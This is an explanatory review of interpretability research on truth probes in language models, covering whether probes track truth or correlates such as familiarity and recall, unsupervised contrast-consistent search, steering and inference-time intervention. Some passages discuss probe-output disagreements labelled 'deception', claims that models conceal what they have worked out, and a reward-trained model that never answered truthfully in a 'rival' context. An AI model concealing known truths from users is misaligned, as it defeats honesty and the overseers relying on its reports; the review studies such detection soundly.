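A stricter cut-off only partly compensates for a probe's poor transfer to new domains. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in a new domain. With the usual cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A much stricter cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

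## Whether the signal is truth or something that goes with it

A probe that sorts "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Peru" may be detecting truth. But the true sentence is also the more likely string of words, the one that people believe and the more familiar of the two. As long as these properties occur together, a high score can't tell them apart. That takes statements on which they disagree, such as a popular misconception or an obscure truth:

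| Statement | True | Likely wording | Widely believed | Familiar | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans use only ten per cent of their brains. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mâcon is in France. | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Peru. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A student once stayed awake for eleven days. | yes | no | no | no | no |

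The signal could also reflect whether the model has recalled something about the subject, rather than whether the statement is true. Successful recall usually goes with familiarity, so separating them requires an experiment on the model's internal computation.

A probe's score on one of these statements can be hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a dataset's labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what a model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. Similarly, if a probe gives the sentence about brains a high score, the model may represent common opinion, or it may represent truth and be mistaken about brains. Misconceptions that the model rejects when asked directly make a cleaner test, because a probe should score them high if it tracks common opinion and low if it tracks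 truth.

### Likely words and possible events

Negation separates truth from likelihood, and the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on both statements and their negations passed that test. Likelihood also differs from plausibility. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions in which every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave impossible events a higher probability than merely unlikely ones. For example, the models gave a high probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The word "brake" is closely associated with cars, and such an association can make a word likely even when the sentence is absurd.

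The activations contain better information about plausibility than these probabilities do. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sets of sentences in which someone cools a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took the difference between the two sentences' activations at the full stop and averaged these differences to get a direction, much as in mass-mean probing. They then compared how far each sentence in a new pair lay along that direction.

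In the five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, these directions on average matched or beat sentence probability in every comparison. Some test pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The hardest distinction was between improbable and impossible events. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the directions told these apart with roughly 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

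Lepori and colleagues also compared the activations with human judgments. They fitted a regression that used a sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how many people would call the event possible. For Gemma-2-9B, some of the results were:

| Someone is about to… | People | From the activations | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
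| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The directions also reflected disagreement between people. Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that where people split evenly, the models "were assigning roughly 50% probability as well", though these probabilities came from the regression, which the researchers had fitted to people's answers about other sentences. The activations contain the information needed to produce the probabilities, but the models may not combine it as the regression does.

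Plausibility of this kind can't explain why probes work on statements about cities, because "The city of Chicago is in Canada" breaks no law of nature. Lepori and colleagues compared their directions with human ratings but not with truth probes. A direct comparison would need plausible falsehoods and implausible truths that the model has learned. If a truth probe scored the claim that the student went eleven days without sleep as low as the claim of five years, it would be detecting plausibility.

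### Common opinion and a search without labels

A probe can pick up common opinion from its labels, because people label what they believe as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels because they wanted to find out what a model had learned even where people might be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, is the one Levinstein and Herrmann later tested on negations.

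The researchers answer each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻)) and record the activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the difference due to the last word alone. Then they train a probe p on the loss already described, (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², which is lowest when the probe's outputs are consistent and confident.

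Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero. The method answers "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with whichever assignment was more accurate.

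Burns and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense questions. Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The probes could also stay accurate when a model's answers got worse. When the researchers put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, most models' accuracy changed little, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probes' accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

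Burns and colleagues expected the method to find truth because few other features in a model were likely to be so consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency is no such guarantee. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for "Yes" and 1 − h for "No" has a loss of

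> (1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

It therefore has the same loss as a perfect truth probe. A second proof takes any existing probe and, for any chosen set of questions, replaces each of the outputs p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with one minus its value. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the loss formula treats high and low outputs alike. (The original formula slightly favours low outputs, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.) A low loss is therefore not evidence that the probe's answers are right.

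The proofs show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and they might not be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one of them, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed at random by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and asked for the model's own view. The probes classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention Alice, but when it did, they predicted her opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. Two standard methods for finding groups in data gave the same result.

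The loss allows this because exactly one of the two possible answers agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is correct. Exactly one also matches what most people would say, so consistency can't distinguish truth from common opinion either.

The activations still contained information about the reviews. When the researchers plotted them, the points fell into two groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group then divided according to the review. The search had found the more prominent of these two differences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired prompts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge. How prominent an opinion is also depends on the model. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice stated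 her opinion several times.

Researchers can take popular misconceptions that experts reject, label them as false, and check whether a probe trained on other statements also classifies them as false. There is reason to expect some failures, because training that favours frequent claims could lead a model to represent a common mistake as true. This test can help separate truth from popular belief, but not from expert opinion, because the labels come from the experts.

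### Familiar wording

Rewording a statement can make it less familiar to a model without changing whether it is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests the signal this way, using more than 2,000 probes across three probing methods, four model families and four datasets. In all of them, true and false statements became harder to separate as the statements became less like the models' training data. The paper concludes that models depend on brittle surface features and lack stable knowledge.

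This is strong evidence that familiarity affects the signal, but it doesn't show that the signal represents familiarity. A model may fail to work out what an oddly worded sentence means, and so be unable to represent it as true or false. A fall in separability alone fits either explanation, but they differ on where the reworded sentences should move. If the probe detects familiarity, reworded truths should move towards the false side, whereas if the model has failed to interpret the sentences, reworded truths and falsehoods should both move towards the boundary.

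### Recall without truth

A model can recall something about a subject and still give a false answer. Given the text "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may produce "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training data. The same association would give the right answer if the text were "Barack Obama taught law in the city of". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth. (The paper says that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland without any association to support it.

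To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 incomplete sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, to LLaMA-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was not. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

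They then tested how well different kinds of information could separate each type of error from correct answers. The AUROC scores for LLaMA were:

| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
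| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe can therefore detect most errors like "Portland" but few like "Chicago". Even its success with errors like "Portland" is weak evidence of a truth signal, because the subject's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, detects them nearly as well without any access to the model. Neither popularity nor probability helps detect associated errors, so the last-token probe must be using something else to reach 0.69. That could be a faint truth signal or a clue such as which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

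Training also affected the two types of error differently. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of this type, but only 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of questions with associated errors. These low rates matter because associated errors occur mostly with well-known subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. Such errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular third of subjects, compared with 14% for the most popular third.

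The sorting method makes associated errors somewhat similar to correct answers, because an error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. Cheang and colleagues accept this for the attention results. As a partly independent check, they disrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, which changed associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

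A more serious limit is that the last-token activation is taken just before the model answers, when there is no statement yet to judge. A model that recalls "Chicago" by association might still reject "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" when it processes the complete sentence. Cheang and colleagues have shown that recall explains these activations well, and that probes at this point are a poor way to find confident mistakes. Finding out whether the models also have a truth signal would require giving them the errors they make by association as statements and testing whether they can recognize any as false.

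### The question and the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations after they had answered, to predict whether an answer was wrong. They used twelve open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of general-knowledge questions. When a model says that the capital of South Carolina is Columbia, the probe's prediction could be based on information from the connection between the question and the answer, or from the answer alone.

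To distinguish these cases, Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the key words in the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction reversed in some cases, which they called question-anchored, and stayed the same in the others, which they called answer-anchored. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words in the question had little effect. When they ran the model on its answer alone, the probe's output changed substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones.

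Another test kept the correct answer but replaced the subject of the question with one from a different question, so that "Columbia" was given as the answer to a question about some other state or country. The probe's prediction reversed much more often in the question-anchored cases. This is good evidence that the question-anchored signal depends on whether the answer fits the question. However, a randomly chosen subject usually makes the old answer wrong and also has no association with it, so the test can't distinguish truth from association. To do that, it would have to include pairs like Obama and Chicago, where the association is strong but the answer is wrong.

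An answer-anchored signal is harder to interpret as truth. The word "Columbia" is neither true nor false by itself, so a probe that could sort such one-word answers without the question would have to rely on something else, perhaps how common the word is as an answer. But many of the answers were longer. In Luo and colleagues' example, the model adds that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House. A model could check that claim without the question, so some answer-anchored signals may still depend on facts about the world.

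Question-anchored answers were more often correct and involved more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use the question when they have the relevant knowledge and fall back on patterns in their own answers when they don't. This agrees with the recall study, in which the subject had less influence on answers about obscure people and places. But the link with accuracy may partly come from how question-anchored answers are defined. If removing the question generally shifts the probe towards predicting "incorrect", its "correct" predictions are the most likely to reverse, and most of the answers it labelled "correct" will be correct.

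A second classifier could tell from the activations which of the two types a case was, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the models. Luo and colleagues describe this as self-awareness, but the classifier might only be detecting how popular the subject is. Even so, adjusting the attention between answer and question according to the predicted type raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3-8B's wrong answers from 0.89 to 0.94 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.79 on another.

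### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes have only two labels, so they must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", using statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so its knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. Whether a statement about a nonexistent city is false is a separate question.

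Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe combines three linear classifiers, each of which separates one kind of statement (true, false or invented) from the other two. A softmax converts their scores into three probabilities. The probe examines every token in a statement, not just the last, and learns which ones carry the signal. They also set its cut-offs on separate statements so that its answer includes the correct label with a chosen frequency. When the evidence is unclear, the answer can contain more than one label.

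Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the three-way probe was more accurate than ordinary truth probes and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The ordinary probes often classified invented statements confidently as true or false. They also produced confident classifications at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained any claim. This is a good reason not to treat a probe's confidence as the model's confidence.

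The third signal may represent a lack of knowledge, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose, but every invented statement also contains made-up names, so a classifier could do well by detecting those. Statements about real events that took place after a model's training would be a better test, and the researchers suggest using statements from later periods.

They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood along a single axis. The way they trained the probes could produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites along the first coordinate. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for the false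 statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles because both also point away from the invented statements.

Dies and colleagues used the same 16 models and the same type of probe when they changed the definition of truth. They relabelled another group of statements as true, trained the probe again, and counted how many predictions changed. One group consisted of invented statements and another of familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." As a control, they used random vectors with roughly the same average and spread as real activations. The percentages of changed predictions were:

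| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 4.8 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Fictional statements | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Random vectors | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

(The counts in the paper put the 8.2% for fictional definitions closer to 9%.)

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears in many texts about a cartoon, so models can learn to distinguish it from real places, while invented cities resemble real ones that a model hasn't encountered. The random vectors are a problem for this explanation because relabelling them also changed few predictions, even though no model is familiar with them.

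Distance fits the results better. On the measure that Dies and colleagues used to compare groups of activations, false statements about cities were 0.40 from the true ones, invented statements 0.58, random vectors 1.37 and fictional statements 2.28. A probe can include a remote group by adding a component along that group's direction, which barely affects the other statements. But a group close to the false statements is hard to include without moving the boundary between true and false. Familiarity may partly explain why fiction is so far away, though the fictional statements also differed from the rest in style.

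The groups were closest together for word definitions, with false statements only 0.14 from the true ones and invented statements 0.33 away. Relabelling the invented definitions caused the probe to reclassify about a third of all test statements from true to not true, so which definitions it classified as true depended heavily on how the researchers had labelled the invented ones.

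## Whether the model uses the truth signal

Even if a probe detected only truth, that would not show that the model uses the signal, because later layers may respond to only part of the information in the residual stream.

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, (a, b, c). Both a and b are 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while c is always 0. The later layers compute a + c, and the model answers "TRUE" if the sum is positive and "FALSE" if it is negative. A probe that reads b classifies every statement correctly, but b has no effect on the answer.

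To find out what does affect the answer, researchers change the activation by steering, by patching or by ablation, which removes part of it. For a false statement, the results would be:

| Change | New activation | a + c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | FALSE |
| Steering: add 2 to b | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | FALSE |
| Steering: add 2 to a | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | TRUE |
| Ablation: set a to 0 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | undecided |
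| Patching: copy a from a true statement | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | TRUE |
| Steering: add 2 to c | (−1, −1, 2) | 1 | TRUE |

The last row shows that successful steering doesn't prove a direction represents truth. Raising c makes the model answer "TRUE" to every statement, although c carries no information about any of them. In a real model, c might be a general tendency to agree, and a vector that contains some of it would change answers for a reason unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark took their directions from statements presented without a question, so the model had nothing to answer. That makes this explanation less likely for their interventions but doesn't exclude it.

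Ablation has a different weakness. If the later layers computed a + b + c, and b were enough to produce the right answer without a, removing a would not change the answer, and the model would seem not to have used a. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after the ablation to check whether the property is still readable. In one of its tests, on sequences of nested brackets, deleting the first probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe could read the property as well as before. The later layers depended on that direction, but the test could not show whether they needed the property, because the ablation had not removed it.

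### What the probe weights and what the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe of the kind that Bürger and colleagues had developed. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activity fᵢ, a probe with weights w has a score of about

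> w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each one. They also ranked the features by how much a small change in fᵢ would change the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

The researchers then told the model to answer incorrectly and subtracted different groups of features. Subtracting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and subtracting 54 changed it for 27%. Subtracting equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe changed it for about 6%, and subtracting random features changed it for 1%.

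The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the shared features had to rank high for their estimated effect on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The researchers interpret this as removing evidence for truth, but removing a tendency to answer "True", like c in the example, would produce the same pattern.

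*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that, after training with rewards, never answered truthfully in a "rival" context, although a linear probe could recover the truth from its activations without error. Steering along the probe's direction at four strengths, with 1,000 trials for each, produced no truthful answers. The strongest push was at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, so a larger one might have worked. The test also could detect only an increase in truthful answers, because the model gave none without steering.

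### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make a model more truthful by steering. It began with the finding that probes on LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's own answers. The researchers trained a probe on the output of each attention head, using questions followed by true or false answers. The probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate, while many others were close to chance.

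They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output of each one every time the model produced a token:

> new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the mass-mean direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and α sets the strength. The preferred value of α was 15, so the intervention shifted each head's output by 15 standard deviations, probably far outside its normal range.

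The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't get a high score by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also measured how often the model ranked a truthful answer first among several given answers. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Main score, before | Main score, after | Ranking, before | Ranking, after |
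|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 27.8 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 33.3 | 38.9 |

(The LLaMA-7B test used fewer questions to find the directions.)

Random directions raised the main score for LLaMA-7B by less than one point, so disturbing the heads was not enough to produce the effect. But the intervention changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked the given answers. Stronger settings produced more "I have no comment" replies, and the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. TruthfulQA also contains many questions with false assumptions, as Joshi and colleagues noted. A direction that made a model more cautious or more inclined to disagree could therefore raise its score without changing how it represented the facts. The same directions raised scores by only 1.5 to 4.7 points on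 three other sets of questions, which did not focus on misconceptions.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether the selected heads had any special connection with truth. They repeated the experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. With the original method, heads with accurate probes worked much better than random ones. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each group of heads, and random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Both came close to what training the output matrices of all the attention layers for truthfulness achieved. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked equally well, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

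Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. An optimized edit can introduce a pattern that the head never produces by itself, so it can change the behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it. Finding a truth signal therefore requires more than changing a model's answers, though the result doesn't show that models lack one.

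Most later work has tried to improve the intervention. According to *Steering When Necessary* (2025), using the same strength everywhere can turn right answers into wrong ones, and adjusting the strength to each answer works much better. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) describes LITO, a method that generates answers at several strengths and selects the most accurate. The gains have been modest on some newer models. In *LinEAS* (2025), two methods with 1,024 examples improved multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by up to about 5 or 7 points, depending on the scoring rule. With 32 examples, one of the methods made two Qwen models perform worse than they did without steering.

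### How context moves a statement

A model that uses a truth signal to follow a text should treat a sentence differently if an earlier sentence supports or contradicts it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on two versions of OLMo-7B. One of its prompts asks whether the shortest period of daylight in New York occurs in December or June. Two premises follow, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during the winter there, each described as "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt ends with a hypothesis, such as that "June" is a correct answer.

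The researchers used probes to read a probability p(H) for the hypothesis, with and without the premise. The premise effect, PE, is the change that an affirmed premise produces:

> PE = p(H | premise affirmed) − p(H)

Four error scores compare other changes with this one:

> E1 = |p(H | random characters) − p(H)| / |PE|
>
> E2 = |p(H | unrelated premise) − p(H)| / |PE|
>
> E3 = max((p(H | premise denied) − p(H)) / PE, 0)
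>
> E4 = |p(H | premise denied) − p(H | premise affirmed)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should be zero because random characters and unrelated premises are no reason to change the verdict. E3 should be zero if the model treats the text's assertions as true, since denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more probable. E4 should be zero if the model relies only on its own evaluation of the premise.

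Suppose the probability is 0.5 without a premise, 0.8 after an affirmed premise, 0.65 after an unrelated one and 0.6 after a denied one. Then PE is 0.3, E2 is 0.5, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67. The sum of E3 and E4 is always at least 1, so they can't both be zero.

For Llama-2-7B, the logistic probe at its most accurate layer had these scores:

| Test data | Probe's training text | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
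|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science questions | With premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Descriptions of pictures | Without premises | 84% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Descriptions of pictures | With premises | 94% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

On average, relevant premises shifted the probes' readings of the hypotheses in the right direction. For entailed answers to science questions, the first probe's average rose from 0.50 to 0.78, and for contradicted ones it fell to 0.24. But E1 and E2 are close to 1 for probes trained without premises, so a line of random characters typically shifted the reading about as much as a relevant premise did. Training on text with premises reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. E1 and E2 count shifts in either direction, so they measure how unstable the reading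 is, not whether it leans towards true or false.

On the science questions, low values of E3 and high values of E4 suggest that the models mostly followed what the text asserted. The later layers of OLMo's instruction-trained version did this more than those of its base version. For Llama-2-7B on the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe both performed above chance and was unaffected by the premises. These probes therefore detect something closer to "true according to this text" than to a fixed record of the facts.

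The researchers then changed the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B. At layers 8 to 14, they moved affirmed premises towards the false side and used a probe to measure the later hypotheses along the same direction. The probability the probe gave to entailed hypotheses fell, and the probability it gave to contradicted ones rose, by about ten percentage points at most. This is evidence that the model uses the signal, because a change at one sentence affected how the model processed another in the way that logic requires. The evidence is limited, however, because the experiment did not measure the effect in the model's answers. The researchers also made the change at the words "correct" and "incorrect" and the full stop after them, so it may have altered what the text seemed to say about the premise, not the model's own evaluation of it.

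### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues, who doubted that disagreements between probes and outputs show that models lie, studied them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two open models from 2019 and 2021. They used search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and the factual claims in CREAK. They compared the probability that the model gave to each answer with the reading of a linear probe on the final layer. For GPT-J, the accuracies in per cent were:

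| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

They call a disagreement "confabulation" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and "deception" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They don't mean that the model intends to deceive. They use "heterogeneity" for cases where the model and the probe do well on different questions.

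"Deception" was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and the model's accuracy was at chance. The experiment used only one prompt wording, which Liu and colleagues thought was probably a poor one.

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers to which a probe gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. After further training on questions and answers, GPT2-XL was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but slightly less accurate on BoolQ.

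The improvement on SciQ from averaging is harder to explain by calibration. Adding the model's answer would not have helped if the probe had already captured everything in it. The probe and the answer seem to reflect partly different information, perhaps because the model uses some information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much simpler cause for one extreme disagreement between a probe and a model's answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half the arguments were valid, and the rest were invalid because of a small change, such as an added negation or two swapped roles. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy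 was exactly 50%, but a linear probe distinguished valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on new argument structures.

The verdict was also present in the model's output. With only two permitted answers, the choice depends on the difference

> m = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. Valid arguments usually had a higher m than invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but every value was positive, so the model always answered "YES". The average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0% on structures not used to choose the cut-off. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead moved the average of m almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about the same level, while the ranking of the arguments stayed much the same.

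Larger Qwen3 models had less trouble with the cut-off:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with an adjusted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free answers mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

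These results cast doubt on many claims that a model hides what it has worked out. The excess of "YES" answers did not come from training the model to please people, since the base version of the 0.6B model already had it. Villuri and colleagues distinguish a misplaced cut-off from concealment, in which a probe can read a verdict that does not reach the output logits, and from absence, in which there is no verdict in the logits or for the probe to read. They found something like absence when the small model had to follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid (AUROC of 0.54 for m and 0.58 for the probe). With two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so some of the information the probe could read hardly reached the answer.

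Adjusting the cut-off can't fix every failure. The 4B model's ranking was almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.03) in one arrangement where the letters A and B replaced "YES" and "NO". The high probe scores also need some caution, since a probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, apparently because some altered conclusions sounded implausible. For conclusions with swapped roles, however, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model did compare those conclusions with the premises. The task tested whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether it is true.

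### A probe frozen after the first answer

A probe trained to detect correct answers might instead be detecting how firmly a model will keep to an answer. The two are hard to separate in a single exchange, so Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated them by adding a second message. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 general-knowledge questions, and Tran trained a linear probe to predict from the last layer whether each answer was correct. Tran then froze the probe and had the user ask again, agree with the answer, offer a wrong answer or supply the correct one.

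The study compared the probe with three other measures of confidence: a number that the model stated, the average probability of the tokens in its answer, and P(True), the probability that the model chose "true" when asked to judge its own answer. The average changes after the second message were:

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
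| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Supplies the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

When the user only asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong. The probe's reading for these answers rose by 0.38 on average, although nothing had made them more likely to be true. The reading rose by 0.64 when the model switched to a correct answer supplied by the user, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran therefore describes the reading as a measure of persistence, because it tracks the answer the model keeps. After the user had offered wrong answers, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while P(True)'s AUROC stayed at about 0.86.

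Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat or offering the option to abstain corrected none. Giving the model the correct answer corrected 75 to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

The probe result is less general than the paper's title might suggest. In the main analysis, Tran applied the probe to the questions used to train it. On new questions, the probe's reading still rose clearly on persistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and rose less in Llama-3-8B (0.12 to 0.20). The change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B, negative in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and inconsistent in Qwen2.5-14B. Tran did no steering, so a persistent answer might raise the probe's reading even if the signal being read does not contribute to the persistence.

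### Used, readable, or more than one signal

The best evidence that models use a truth signal in prediction comes from interventions whose effects carry over from one kind of text to another. Marks and Tegmark used directions found in statements about cities to change verdicts on Spanish words, and steering in Llama-3-8B raised the probability of correct completions. Schouten and colleagues changed the premises and showed that the model uses the signal within its computation, but not that the signal affects the final answer. The effect seems small in ordinary factual recall, where Ying and colleagues' domain-specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. Inference-time intervention had much larger effects, but they are weaker evidence about truth because caution and disagreement could have produced part of them.

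Tran's frozen probe shows only that the truth signal can be read, and so does the margin by which Villuri and colleagues' probe outperformed the output logits. The same is true of most of the high probe scores in earlier experiments, including many from probes that transferred between topics.

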